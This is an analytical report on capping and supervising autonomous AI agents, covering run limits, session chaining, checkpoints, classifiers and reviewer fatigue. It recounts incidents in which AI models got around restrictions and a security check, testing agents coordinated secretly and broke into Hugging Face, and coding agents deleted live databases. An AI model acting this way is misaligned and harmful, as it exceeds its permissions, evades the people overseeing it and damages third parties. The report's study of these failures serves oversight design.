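*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested five models on 180 scenarios in which a simulated attacker tried to draw them into unsafe behaviour, first with up to four turns and then with up to ten. The unsafe rate rose most clearly in the category for errors that build up over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%. The extra turns also gave the attacker more attempts, so the comparison can't show how much length would matter with an ordinary user.

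The best account of persistence comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. When staff began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas previous models had stopped and returned to the user.

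In one evaluation, OpenAI told a model to post its results only in an internal Slack channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. After about an hour, the model got past its restrictions and posted them there. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A 30-minute cap would probably have stopped it, unless the next run had continued the attempt. On another occasion, the model disguised what it was doing to get past a security check that had blocked it. It told the user this openly in its comments, so a person who read them at a checkpoint could have stepped in.

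OpenAI paused access to the model. The company wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added trajectory-level monitoring, which judges a sequence of actions by where it leads. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The replay was not a demanding test, because it covered few cases and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing twice. None of the measures OpenAI described limited the length of a run.

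### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks went beyond their restrictions, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had traced the agents to OpenAI, reported more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents averaged about 160 actions an hour over those four and a half days. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they were inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half of those days.

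Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but together they gradually opened a way in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident's start to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers by the next day. The agents used each piece of access to get the next, and no short stretch of their work would have been enough to get that far.

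Longer effort seems to have made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI found that some agents tried increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning, but agents also spent more effort on harder tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. An agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up has a reason to try forbidden methods, and the evidence doesn't separate the effect of that incentive from the effect of time.

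Nor did one agent do all this in a single long run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Dividing the recovered actions equally gives

17,600 ÷ 700 ≈ 25 actions per agent.

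Some agents surely did much more than others, and investigators did not recover every action. The agents also worked on their assigned tasks and sent an average of 58 messages each, so a cap on all their actions would have been reached sooner than this figure suggests. Still, a limit of 100 attack-related actions per agent might have interrupted very few of them. Osogami's action graph would count the actions of all 700 together, but only if somebody knew they were cooperating.

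Interruptions didn't end the activity. In early July the agents overloaded an internal OpenAI service, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had set up a new way to communicate. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people leading the July response didn't know what those signs meant. Forlini reports that the company learned of the breach only a week after it happened. A daily review of the runs would have given OpenAI several chances to discover it earlier, provided that the reviewers understood what they saw.

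Other safeguards were missing too. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though this is probably too optimistic because the company had improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. In later tests, the harness and instructions that OpenAI uses for its public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even much smaller effects would suggest that the conditions the agents ran under mattered at least as much as how long they ran.

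### Damage within seconds

Many of the worst accidents with coding agents happen very quickly. In April 2026, an agent running in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and reports that the backups were lost too. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy in July and destroyed it, and backups recovered only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted more than 460 files a second.

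No practical time limit would have stopped these deletions once they began. Requiring approval before the agent touched a live database could have prevented the data loss, as could backups the agent could not reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar failure of access control, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

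News stories can't show how common such accidents are, because journalists choose the striking ones. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, but Cyera sells security software, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs went well. The nine seconds at PocketOS cover only the deletion. An agent that deletes a database in nine seconds may have been working for five minutes or five hours beforehand. If it had lost track of a rule in that time, a cap might have made the deletion less likely, even though it couldn't have stopped the deletion partway.

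### Which dangers a cap addresses

These accidents rule out the strongest form of the short-episode argument if one wrong action is enough for a catastrophe. A cap can still limit damage that people know how to undo, as in the overnight billing job. It helps against forgotten instructions only if the next run starts with the full instructions and without the last run's errors. A harness that repeats the rules can provide much of the same protection while the agent keeps working.

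Caps are most useful against harm that takes a long time to prepare. Suppose a harmful plan needs 1,000 steps in a row and the agent must stop for review every 100. The plan has to get past nine reviews before its final step. If each review has only an even chance of catching it, the chance that it gets past them all is

0.5<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.002, or about one in 500.

Even rather poor reviewers would then give good protection against a long plan, but none against a deletion that happens between two reviews. The calculation assumes that each review is an independent chance to notice the plan. A reviewer who misses it at step 100 may also miss it at step 200, especially if the agent is hiding it. Ten agents could also split the plan, take 100 steps each, and finish it before anyone had reviewed any of them.

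## What to limit: time, actions, computing, money or scope

A cap of 100 steps can allow very little work or a great deal, since a step could be anything from reading one line of a file to rewriting a whole database. Anyone who sets a cap has to choose what to count and whose work to include, and every choice leaves some way for a run to grow, even when nobody is trying to get around the limit.

### Wall-clock time

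The harness can enforce a time limit with an ordinary timer, whatever the agent is doing. The limit controls how long people go without looking, which matters most when a fault does more damage the longer it continues. It doesn't control how much the agents do in that time, which also depends on their speed and number. Suppose an agent splits a job among 20 subagents, each ten times as fast as a person. In one hour they get through

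1 × 10 × 20 = 200 human hours,

or five 40-hour weeks. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A company might have set the limit for a single slow agent and then installed an update that added subagents. It could count agent-hours instead, meaning the combined time of all the agents, and 20 subagents would then use up one agent-hour in three minutes. But they would still do ten hours of human work in those three minutes.

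Time limits also stop agents that are doing nothing risky. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini writes that Claude cannot tell the time and, left alone, will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. An hour of pointless tests counts as much toward the limit as an hour of changing customer records. If a company raises the limit to allow for slow tests, the agent also gets more time to change records.

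### Number of actions

The harness can count each command the agent issues. This action count avoids both problems with time limits, because a faster agent reaches the limit sooner and Osogami's rule adds together the actions of cooperating agents. It also tracks how many times an agent can look at a result and decide what to do next, so it is a suitable limit when the danger is a plan that needs many decisions.

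However, a single action can have a large effect. An agent that has to correct 1,000 billing records could edit them one at a time, or write and run a script that corrects them all, which takes two actions. With a limit of 100 actions, the first method stops after 100 records, while the second finishes. The limit therefore favours scripts, and a mistake in a script can damage every record at once.

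Large actions also weaken the evidence from shorter runs. An agent that can type its own commands has 95 printable characters to choose from, and

95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>,

so it can type about six million times as many ten-character strings as there are ten-step sequences for an agent with 20 fixed actions. Most of the strings aren't working commands, but real commands are often much longer than ten characters.

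Osogami accepts that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are so open-ended that its developer can't ensure that each is safe. Taken literally, that would rule out most coding agents, which run code they have just written. A developer could instead give the agent a fixed menu of small actions, such as "change up to ten records". Counting actions would then be meaningful, but the agent would be much less useful. For some jobs it would be easier to count effects, because a database can record how many rows an agent has changed whether it used one command or a thousand.

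### Tokens and computing

Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, which providers count for billing. A token limit covers an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so it limits how much planning the agent can do before a person checks on it. Regulators already classify models by the computing used to train them, so it might seem natural to limit computing during a run too.

Osogami argues that limiting computing would not work for advanced agents. Researchers know far less about how ability grows with computing during a run than during training, and the relationship changes with the model, the task and the method of reasoning. A regulator would therefore have little basis for calling any particular amount of computing safe.

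Several organisations might also run the same agent on the same problem without knowing about one another. Many agents search for solutions partly at random, so more copies mean a better chance that one succeeds, but also a better chance that one finds a loophole and breaks an important rule. If each copy has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 100 does is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%,

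even though every copy stays within its own limit.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody can say exactly what counts as one run. An agent might spend a night mapping a company's computer network and save the map, and another agent might read it in a few seconds the following week. The second agent benefits from a night of computing that isn't counted in its own total, and it may have no record of where the map came from. The problem is worse with agents that keep learning. Once an agent has worked out a good sequence of steps, its developer can train the model to produce the whole sequence at once, after which the same ability takes very little computing.

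Servers routinely reuse calculations on a smaller scale. An agent's conversation grows with each step, and servers store their calculations for the earlier text so they don't have to repeat them. SemiAnalysis reports "extremely high prefix reuse" of this kind in agent workloads. Two identical runs can therefore need different amounts of computing, depending on which calculations are still stored.

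Hardware also gets better at running agents. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A limit on tokens avoids this problem, but a better model still gets more done with each token.

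### Money

A spending limit is convenient because it covers different models and subagents in one total. Most users also understand $50 better than ten million tokens. But a dollar limit gets looser every year unless someone updates it.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 cap would buy in one year what $1,300 buys today, and in two years what $16,900 buys today. Keeping the cap equally strict would mean cutting it to $7.69 after one year and to 59 cents after two.

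A regulator couldn't schedule those cuts in advance, because the rate at which prices fall varies too much. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a given level of performance, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also point out that benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to the price of real work.

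Even so, costs are clearly falling, and some dangerous work is already cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A $500 cap would not have covered one such attack. If the cost falls 13-fold in a year, to about $77, the same cap will cover six. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers may also get no bill for each run, so there would be no charge to cap.

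### Human-equivalent time

A company could forbid its agents to attempt any task that would take a skilled person more than, say, a day. This limit tracks the difficulty of the projects an agent can attempt. It would not loosen as models became faster or cheaper, because the task would still take a person just as long.

No instrument can measure during a run how long the task would take a person, so somebody has to estimate it beforehand. That is hard for a job such as "find out why the billing totals are wrong", which might take ten minutes or a month. People may disagree about the figure even after the work is done. Carlini's agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can follow, and Carlini said only that it cost a fraction of what writing it by hand would have. Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared it to the work of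 a strong undergraduate team, but such a team and a single expert would take very different numbers of hours.

Difficulty is also a poor guide to harm, since deleting a live database takes a person less than a minute. And people can often split a long project into tasks that each fit within a one-day limit.

### Scope and number of copies

A scope limit lists what an agent may touch, such as accounts, files and systems, and caps how many copies of the agent can run. The operating system or the service the agent uses can enforce it. The maximum damage an agent could do grows with its scope. Unlike the other limits, a scope limit takes effect as soon as the agent starts.

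Carlini's experiment let agents work for a very long time within a narrow scope. The agents never asked for permission, but each worked in a container, a kind of sandbox, with no internet access. They could waste money or ruin the compiler, but they couldn't break into another company's servers unless they escaped their containers.

A scope limit covers where an agent acts but not where people later use its work. The agents' compiler could still leave the container if somebody installed it. Carlini, who used to test companies' security by breaking into their products, worries about programmers deploying software they have never checked. A scope limit also helps little when the job requires dangerous access. An agent that corrects billing records needs permission to change them, and the same permission lets it change them wrongly.

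Copies need their own limit because agents can start other agents. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that if each agent could start three more, their number would grow exponentially. After five rounds there would be

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents.

GitHub's default allows one each, which gives six agents after five rounds. The growth is much slower, but the chain has no fixed end.

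No single user's settings can control the total number of agents in the world. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Each agent could stay within a strict cap while their combined work kept growing.

### How session chaining works

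Session chaining means doing one long task as many short runs that pass notes or files to one another. It began as an ordinary way to get more work out of agents, which tend to stop partway through a long job and wait for instructions. Carlini's compiler, published in February 2026, shows how it works:

1. Carlini wrote a prompt that described the problem and told Claude to break it into small pieces, keep track of its progress and keep going.
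2. Each of 16 agents got its own container and a copy of the shared code.
3. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another.
4. The agent did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim.
5. The session ended, and a loop a few lines long started a new one in a fresh container. The new agent had no memory of earlier sessions, so it read the project's notes and progress files and chose the next task.

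The loop was endless, although one agent accidentally stopped it with a command that killed its own process. Over two weeks, the agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions, read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

An average session cost about $10 and added 50 lines to the finished program. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted only

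16 × 14 × 24 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 2.7 hours.

A cap of four hours or $20 per session might have interrupted few sessions, though some were surely much longer than average. Interruptions would have lost little work, because the agents could read the notes in the next session and continue.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a project that still needed some human intervention. Carlini watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files and left a random selection to Claude's compiler, so different agents ran into different bugs. In this case, chaining depended on a person splitting one huge task into many small ones that a program could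 check.

The agents couldn't write one part of the compiler compactly enough, so the compiler calls GCC for that part, and late in the project new features frequently broke old ones. Work that is hard to divide or test may be much harder to chain across sessions. But nobody had to approve anything between sessions, so a limit on each session would not have given anyone a reason to check the work.

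### What a cap has to count

To limit chained work, a cap has to add up all the sessions that belong to the same job. GitHub already does something like this for billing in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents automatically when something happens in a project, such as a new bug report. GitHub's *Cost Management* describes how the software groups related runs into "episodes". An episode includes the run that hands out the work, the runs that do it and any that follow up or report on it. The software records which run started which, and totals the runs, tokens and time in each episode.

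GitHub counts how often a workflow follows up on its own outputs, and the count falls back to zero if the records needed for it are missing. That is reasonable for a cost report, which shouldn't include activity that no record supports. In a safety cap, however, a lost record would give the agent a fresh allowance, so the cap should count unexplained work as part of the job.

Carlini's agents would be harder to group, because a loop started them all, rather than one agent starting another, and only the files they shared linked them. A cap would therefore have to include every session that builds on files left by an earlier session, which describes most work on software. If ten programmers each ran an agent for an hour on the same code, they would use up a limit of eight agent-hours before finishing, even if each programmer watched their own agent the whole time. The total would also never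 return to zero, since the code would always contain some earlier agent's work.

A more practical cap would count only work that no person has reviewed. GitHub describes jsweep, an agent that tidies one file a day, carries some memory from each day to the next and submits small changes that people can review. If somebody reviews each day's change, the count never passes one file. If the reviewers fall a month behind, the count reaches about 30, but a cap of ten files would stop the agent once they were ten days behind. Ordinary users who kept up with the reviews would barely notice the cap. But companies would have to record who had reviewed what, and a person who clicked "approve" without reading would reset the count just as a careful reviewer would.

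### Limits in current products

GitHub gives an agent 20 minutes by default, though users can set a longer time. Users can also set a date after which a workflow starts no new runs, though a run already under way may finish. GitHub's *Ephemerals* says this deadline is meant to control costs and prevent workflows from running indefinitely. GitHub also offers an optional limit on how often each user can start a workflow, but by default it exempts everyone with permission to change the project's code.

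Users who run Claude Code from a script can limit the agent's turns or its spending, but Anthropic sets no turn limit by default. The spending limit includes subagents, but it relies on an estimate that can differ from the actual bill, and the agent can exceed the limit. When a user resumes a conversation, the money already spent doesn't count toward the new limit, so a script that ran a conversation once and resumed it five times, with a $5 limit each time, could spend about $30.

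Claude Code can also repeat a task on a schedule. Anthropic ends these tasks after seven days to limit how long a forgotten loop can run, but a user can get more time by canceling the task and creating it again. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* reported a three-day limit when the feature was new. Anthropic also announced that scripted use on subscription plans would draw on a separate monthly credit from 15 June 2026. This is a billing rule, but it applies to the whole account, so starting a new session doesn't reset it.

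Companies seem to have built most of these limits to control costs and to catch accidents, such as loops someone forgot to stop. The limits most clearly meant for safety restrict scope. GitHub, for example, gives its agents read-only access and withholds passwords and keys. The agents can only propose changes, which separate software checks before applying them.

The purpose of a limit affects its details. A company that wants to control costs can sensibly exempt trusted staff, let a run finish and give each new run a new budget. A company worried about what an agent might do would instead apply the limit to the people with the most access, stop runs already under way and carry the total over from one run to the next.

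### Comparing and combining the limits

| Quantity | How to measure it | Danger it tracks | How it fails without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Timer in the harness | Faults that grow until someone looks | Faster and parallel agents do more per hour |
| Actions | Count of commands | Plans that need many decisions | One script can make a thousand changes |
| Tokens or computing | Provider's meter | Long planning without review | Efficiency improves, agents reuse stored results, and a run has no clear boundary |
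| Money | Bill or software estimate | Large volumes of work across many agents | Prices fall about 13-fold a year, and local models may have no bill |
| Human-equivalent time | A person's estimate beforehand | Difficult projects | Estimates are unreliable, and long projects divide into short tasks |
| Scope | List of permissions | The most damage an agent could do | The job may need risky access, and people use the results elsewhere |
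| Number of copies | Count by the harness or provider | Parallel work | Separate users' agents fall outside the count |

The case for combining limits is that they fail in different ways. A time limit alone doesn't restrict how fast agents work or how many run at once. In one hour, 20 subagents working at ten times human speed could do 200 human hours of work, or five working weeks. A limit of four agents would reduce that to at most 40 hours, or one week. Adding a token limit helps with speed, because a faster model uses up its tokens sooner. Adding a money limit as well helps less, because better models weaken token and money limits in much the same way.

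For the overnight billing job, a company might allow one hour, four agents and five million tokens. It might also let the agents change only a copy of the database, so the originals survive if a script damages a thousand records. If the agents work in chained sessions, all the sessions count toward the same limits until somebody reviews the work.

More limits also mean more interruptions, because the job stops at whichever limit it reaches first. If each of four limits would separately stop 5% of harmless jobs, together they could stop up to

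1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 19%

of them if the limits acted independently. The real figure would probably be lower, because a long job tends to run into several limits at once. The combination also leaves two gaps in the billing example. A better model could do more with the same five million tokens, and the programmer could put the damaged copy into service the next morning without checking it.

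## Checkpoints: when an agent must stop for a human

A cap can stop the programmer's agent at 7 p.m., but a person still has to review the work and catch what is wrong. Their chance of catching it depends partly on when the agent stops and how many other stops they have already handled that day.

### Timed and triggered checkpoints

A timed checkpoint stops the agent after a fixed interval, such as an hour or 100 actions, whatever it is doing, while a triggered checkpoint stops it just before a particular kind of action. In the overnight billing job, an hourly checkpoint might stop the agent halfway through a test. A checkpoint triggered by deletion would let it copy and test everything, then stop it before it deleted the original records.

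Only a triggered checkpoint is likely to catch something as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, but somebody has to think of each trigger in advance. An agent that misreads the billing rules at 6.40 p.m. and then enters wrong totals may never trigger a stop, while a person who checks its work at 7 p.m. might spot the mistake.

Developers can also step in before a run begins. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits and planned the work with the agent beforehand, as well as watching it and reviewing the results. People may pay more attention when reviewing a plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Users also reject plans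 to refine them, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught a danger.

Companies that build agents have mostly chosen triggered checkpoints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a shared design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows a person what it intends to do, and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. In Amazon's version, the person can answer yes or no, or take control and change the details of the action before it goes ahead.

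### Irreversible and high-stakes actions

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its changes before they do harm, given the time and money available. An action is high-stakes if getting it wrong would cause a serious loss, even a repairable one. For example, taking a hospital's appointment system offline for an hour is reversible but high-stakes, while sending a meeting reminder to the wrong colleague is irreversible but low-stakes.

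Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses both tests and also considers what an agent's design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember things between sessions. The paper lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. That is a sensible starting list, but many ordinary actions are harder to classify.

An email can't be undone once somebody has read it, but if the harness held outgoing mail for ten minutes, the agent could still cancel it during that time. The stakes depend on the contents and the recipient, and a wrong attachment can matter more than anything in the message.

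Deleting a backed-up file is reversible only if the backup is complete, recent and out of the agent's reach. If the last backup ran at noon and the agent deletes the file at 6 p.m., six hours of work are lost. At PocketOS, the backups were within the agent's reach.

The loss from a small trade is easier to bound. Someone who buys $25 of shares by mistake can sell them and lose a little on the price and fees, and can't lose more than about $25. But an agent that makes 1,000 such trades has put $25,000 at risk without making a large one, so the trigger for stopping should depend on the running total of its trades.

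Taking down published code does not always undo its release, because other people may already have copied it. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on GitHub against instructions, the company quickly closed the submission. Several competitors had already seen the method, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it. If the model had sent the same code to a private project, the company could have withdrawn it easily.

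People don't agree on such cases either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action of a simulated assistant. Twelve approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet and eleven approved a $25 airport lounge pass, though neither was part of the assigned task. Seven let the assistant announce publicly that its user was travelling.

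### Who decides that an action qualifies

The simplest method is a fixed list of which commands need approval and which don't. Ordinary software can enforce it, and an agent can't get past it by persuasion. But the list only matches how a command is written, which may reveal little about what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Allowing this command allows almost anything, while requiring approval for it interrupts a lot of harmless work. Users tend to allow such commands. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python.

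Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier, a model that judges each action in context. Read-only actions skip it because they change nothing, and edits inside the project skip it because people can reverse them with version control. For everything else, a fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but the two stages together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

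In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried caused more problems than it solved.

The agent can also decide when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected records from real users, found that users interrupted more often than the agent asked, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns compared with about 3%. A bigger problem is that an agent asks only when it has doubts. One that mistakes a live database for a test copy, as Claude Opus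 5 did in July, sees no reason to check. Product settings also affect how often it asks. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without clarifying questions.

These weaknesses are a reason to use fixed rules for the few actions where a single miss would be disastrous, and a classifier for the rest. Claude Code allows this combination because a user's rule requiring approval for a particular action still applies when the classifier is on.

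### Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows how people supervised agents when they could largely choose how. With Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions and measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. With its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, it could see only separate actions, so it sampled 998,481 of them at random. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

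The median run stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell slightly while the number of users doubled. *SWE-chat* put the 99.9th percentile at 55 minutes.

As users gained experience, full auto-approval rose from about 20% of sessions to over 40%, but users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong.

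That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a danger. About a third of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. *SWE-chat* found that after roughly 46% of prompts, users waited until the agent had finished its turn and then objected. When a programmer can undo the changes to the code, objecting afterwards is usually soon enough.

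In the public API data, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

The study's estimate that 0.8% of actions were irreversible is rough. Claude judged each action without seeing the full session, so it sometimes lacked the information to tell whether a backup existed or the session was a test. Nearly half of the actions were software work, where people can usually undo a change. An agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions much more often. The data cover only one company's models.

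Anthropic concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells the agent and customers like fewer interruptions. The study also measured what users did, not how much harm followed, so it can't compare accidents with and without approvals. It does support the point about friction, since 99.2% of the approvals would have covered actions that seemed reversible. But this doesn't rule out requiring approval for the remaining 0.8%.

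### How many reviews one person can handle

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions an hour and must stop before every irreversible one. At Anthropic's rate, that means

500 × 0.008 = 4 reviews an hour,

which is easy to manage. With 20 agents, the same person faces 80 reviews an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If they had to approve every action, there would be 10,000 an hour, almost three a second.

If a classifier also wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless actions, each agent needs about two more reviews an hour, which brings the total for 20 agents to 120, or one every 30 seconds. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 people as they approved or refused an agent's requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds when the prompt also set out the relevant history and likely result. At 33 seconds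 each, the 80 reviews needed without false alarms take 44 minutes of every hour, and 120 take 66. These rates come from different groups of users, so the totals are only a guide, but one careful person could supervise about 20 agents at most, even with no other work.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more reviews can make an agent less safe. In its model, every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes the next approval more automatic, so the safest policy sends only some of the risky actions to a person. The result comes from a simulation on scored actions and depends on how quickly people really tire.

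### Approval fatigue and automation bias

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

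The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, and Anthropic published the result while making the classifier its default. Even so, the rate is far too low for those differences to explain comfortably. Nine independent reviews at even odds would let through about one harmful plan in 500. With a 13.6% chance of catching it each time, the figure is

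0.864<sup>9</sup> ≈ 27%,

and with a 5% chance it is 63%. A reviewer who sits down to read an hour's work should do better than somebody who glances at a prompt, but a company that relies on checkpoints needs to find out how much better.

People did better in shorter experiments with more frequent dangers. The 34 participants who had to approve every action of the simulated assistant blocked about 60% of those that went beyond the task, but the session had only 18 actions, and seven of them did so. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half of the requests were unsafe, and people with an ordinary prompt still approved 55% of them. Real agents make harmful requests much less often, so reviewers have more time to get used to saying yes.

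Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. The agents may have improved, which would make some extra trust reasonable, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour but no decline in the language of their reviews.

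Even alert reviewers can show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty work with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the faults were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a fault but misread it.

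Many users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user told the agent to go ahead without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns software companies against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from tiredness or pressure to finish. It suggests showing in each prompt whether people could recover from the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone approve an action if they benefit from its approval. The programmer who wants the billing job finished would then be the wrong person to approve it, although nobody else may understand it as well.

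### Approval that requires understanding

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a much stricter kind of approval in a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Before taking any consequential action, the AI system would have to make sure that a person understood the action's reasons, costs and benefits. It might need to teach the person some background first, and even quiz them. A consequential action could be a large payment or something that seriously affects someone, such as firing them.

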